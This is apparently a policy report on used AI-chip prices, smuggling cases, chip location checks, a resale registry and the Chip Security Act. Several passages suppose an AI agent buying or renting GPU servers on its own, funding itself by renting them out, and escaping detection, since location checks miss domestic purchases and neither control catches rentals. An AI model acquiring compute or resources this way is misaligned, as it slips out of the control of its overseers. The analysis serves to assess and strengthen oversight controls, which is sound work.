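Recent AI chips keep much more of their value than most government surplus, which sells for a small fraction of its original cost. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* puts the median asking price of a refurbished server with eight H100s at $246,000, or 76% of the price of a new one. A shortage has pushed some prices above the original. B200s were selling for 158% of their original price, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

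These prices could fall quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that when new chips arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones, resale values collapse instead of declining smoothly. Used H100 prices have already fallen this way once, from as much as $50,000 each in mid-2024.

Prices for the A100 vary so much that an automated buyer could easily make a mistake. In April 2026 Standard Mobile Company put used ones at $2,800 to $4,500, while listings Philpot found earlier in the year ran from $7,800 to $18,900. Some of the gap is due to the difference between private deals and advertised prices, but A100s also come with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and in two physical forms. One is a card that fits many ordinary servers, and the other is a module that needs a special circuit board, so a cheap module without the board is useless to most buyers.

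### What a working server needs

A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as six ordinary US household circuits can carry. All of that power turns into heat, which the building's cooling has to remove. Servers that share one job also need fast network links. Philpot warns that used servers often need new memory and storage, both of which have become expensive.

Chips also fail. Philpot cites Meta's record of 148 GPU failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 6% of the chips a year. An agent can run a working server remotely, but someone has to replace broken parts on site.

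### What a million dollars buys

The example below assumes a US buyer with $1 million to spend in the first year. The server price is Hashrate Index's median asking price, and the other figures are round-number assumptions.

| Cost | First year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three refurbished servers, with 24 H100s in all | $738,000 | $246,000 each |
| Transport, network equipment and installation | $50,000 | Assumption |
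| Data-center space | $72,000 | 30 kilowatts at $200 per kilowatt a month |
| Electricity | $51,000 | 30 kilowatts plus 30% for cooling, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Spare parts | $37,000 | 5% of the server price |
| Part-time technician | $50,000 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **$998,000** | |

The servers make up 74% of the first year's cost, whereas the machines and auction fees made up 20% in the workshop example. Skill at finding bargains is therefore worth much more in this market. Halving the server price would save $369,000.

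Renting provides more computing in the first year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October rents of $2.74 an hour in transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At $2.74, the same $998,000 would rent about 42 H100s around the clock for a year, compared with the 24 bought. Owning costs less in later years, because the three servers cost only $210,000 a year to run. The buyer breaks even after about 26 months at the transaction rent, or 18 months at the advertised rent, and sooner if the servers keep some resale value.

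A buyer may not be able to rent, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found early in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

The 24 chips provide far less computing than a large AI company uses. Philpot reports that OpenAI was aiming for up to 5 gigawatts of computing in 2026, about 128,000 times the 39 kilowatts that the three servers draw with cooling. Even the eBay cluster would need only about 10 megawatts, or 0.2% of the target.

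Training a leading model on the three servers would also be impractical. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running nonstop at 40% of that speed, the 24 chips would do about 3 × 10²³ operations in a year. They would need 33 years to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Running an existing model takes much less. Each server has 640 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The buyer could therefore keep three copies of a large downloadable model running, each handling many requests at once.

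A server can also earn money with very little labor. If its owner rented out all eight chips at $2.74 an hour each, all year, the server would bring in $192,000 and cost $70,000 to run. This makes servers a much better fit than machine tools for Qu and colleagues' self-funding agents. An agent would still need $246,000 to start, and a court could have the server seized.

### How many chips are going astray

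*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown. Because nobody counts successful smuggling, a 2025 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has a wide range. It puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

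Prices are indirect evidence that export controls slow the trade without stopping it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers there were openly offering B300 servers in November 2026 for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. A markup that large suggests the servers are hard to get, even though some are still available.

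Enforcement raises the price of used chips too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. If those servers have eight chips each, that is about $10,000 a chip, close to Stoa's price. So smugglers seem to have much more to gain from the newest chips than from old ones, at least for now.

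### Which control failed

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department accused three people of illegally moving $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China (NBC, relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). At Hashrate Index's price for new H100 servers, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips, so this case could account for a large part of the illegal trade.

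AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

A Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 scrutinized Nvidia's own checks. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China.

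Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that some efforts to inspect Megaspeed's shipments had been blocked. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

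| Case | Status | Control that failed, if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, servers worth about $390 million | Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 | The server suppliers' check on the stated end user |
| Florida, about 400 A100s | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 | The check that the buyer's declared business was real |
| Texas, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | A company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 | Export declarations, which rely on the exporter's description of the goods |
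| $2.5 billion of servers and technology | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 | Checks on where the servers would end up |
| Russia, over 8,000 chips | Press report | Control over resale by the first foreign buyer |
| Megaspeed | Under investigation, with no proof of smuggling | Inspection, if a customer could block it |

Almost all these controls depend on what a buyer or exporter says. Most of the cases involve new equipment, so the used market doesn't appear to be the main source of diverted chips. It could become a bigger source as today's chips age, because a reseller usually has less contact with Nvidia than the first buyer did and may know less about export law.

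### Checking a chip's location

A delay-based location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied.
3. The landmark server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

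No signal can travel faster than light, and signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the greatest possible distance by fiber is:

distance ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2

A reply to Singapore within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But a slow reply doesn't prove that the sender is far away. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a building in Singapore with a slow connection.

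*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Washington policy institute IAPS, finds that checking chips' locations could work through software alone and would be fairly cheap. CSET agrees that these checks are feasible, though at a "non-trivial cost", and that they scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows. It favors using both, with inspectors following up leads from the location checks. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks.

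Resale makes the location check harder to interpret. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the check gives little information during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. A used server goes through that stage again each time it changes hands. If 5% of a million tracked chips were resold each year, and each spent 60 days in warehouses and trucks, about 8,200 chips would not respond to the check on any given day for an innocent reason, and a diverted chip that somebody had disconnected would look the same.

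Older chips are a further problem because someone would have to update the software on servers that have already had two or three owners. The A100 also lacks the built-in identity checks that Nvidia introduced with the H100, so its signatures would probably be easier to fake.

### A title document for chips

A chip registry would supply much of this missing information by recording each chip's serial number, owner and intended location. The buyer and seller would both report every sale. Used cars already have a similar record in their title documents.

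CSET recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it is sold. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each successive owner of a chip could assume that someone else is reporting its location.

The registry would be most useful if it covered sales within the United States. Location checks are meant to catch chips that enter the wrong country, so they would not flag an agent that bought three servers and ran them in Ohio. A registry could show that one principal had bought 24 chips from three sellers. This is easier than inferring a secret project from purchases of many different goods, because the body running the registry only has to count one kind of product.

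Owners need a reason to register their chips, and manufacturers could provide one by limiting repairs and software updates to registered chips. This would be little trouble for honest owners and would make unregistered chips less valuable.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would require chips to have a security mechanism before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

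A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The deadlines are also long, with up to a year before the main requirement applies.

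The revised bill covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. This would include a used server sold within Malaysia, but not one sold from Texas to Ohio.

The Chip Security Act was not law by early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators were considering including the Chip Security Act in that bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Separately, Sputnik reports that the Commerce Department said in June that it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries.

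### Objections from industry and on privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account.

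Three security companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill also have a commercial interest in it, because they develop location technology. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

A more basic objection is that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks alone, but they still give investigators a lead when a chip that should be in Singapore isn't there.

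Nvidia has also argued publicly against putting backdoors or remote off switches in its chips, because attackers could exploit them. A location check doesn't need an off switch, but it adds software that could contain security flaws.

The privacy objection is stronger for the registry than for the location check. A delay measurement gives only a rough distance and doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. A registry would list who owns valuable equipment and where they keep it, which for a hobbyist may be a home address. Most hobbyists wouldn't have to register if the requirement started at one full server of eight chips. The registry could also withhold names from sellers, as with the named person for controlled goods.

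### Applying the scaling test

| Question | Seller's check on the end user | Location check | Registry with resale reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Hardly | Yes, since every diverted chip is another that can go missing | Yes, if the registry adds up each principal's chips |
| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Almost entirely | No, as long as the chip's key stays secret | Partly, though the seller's report is a second account |
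| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Yes, for later orders | Not for long, because the check repeats | Yes, until a location check or visit contradicts the entry |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | Only if someone recovers the chips | No, but investigators learn that a chip is missing | No, but investigators know whom to ask |

The location check and the registry are much more useful together. When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, it is probably in transit if the registry shows a recent sale, but worth inspecting if no sale is recorded. Inspections require resources, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes those of the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely constrained. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

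Neither system would detect a rental, because the chips stay with the same owner in the same building. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An agent could rent computing power in the same way, and only the cloud company could ask who was paying.
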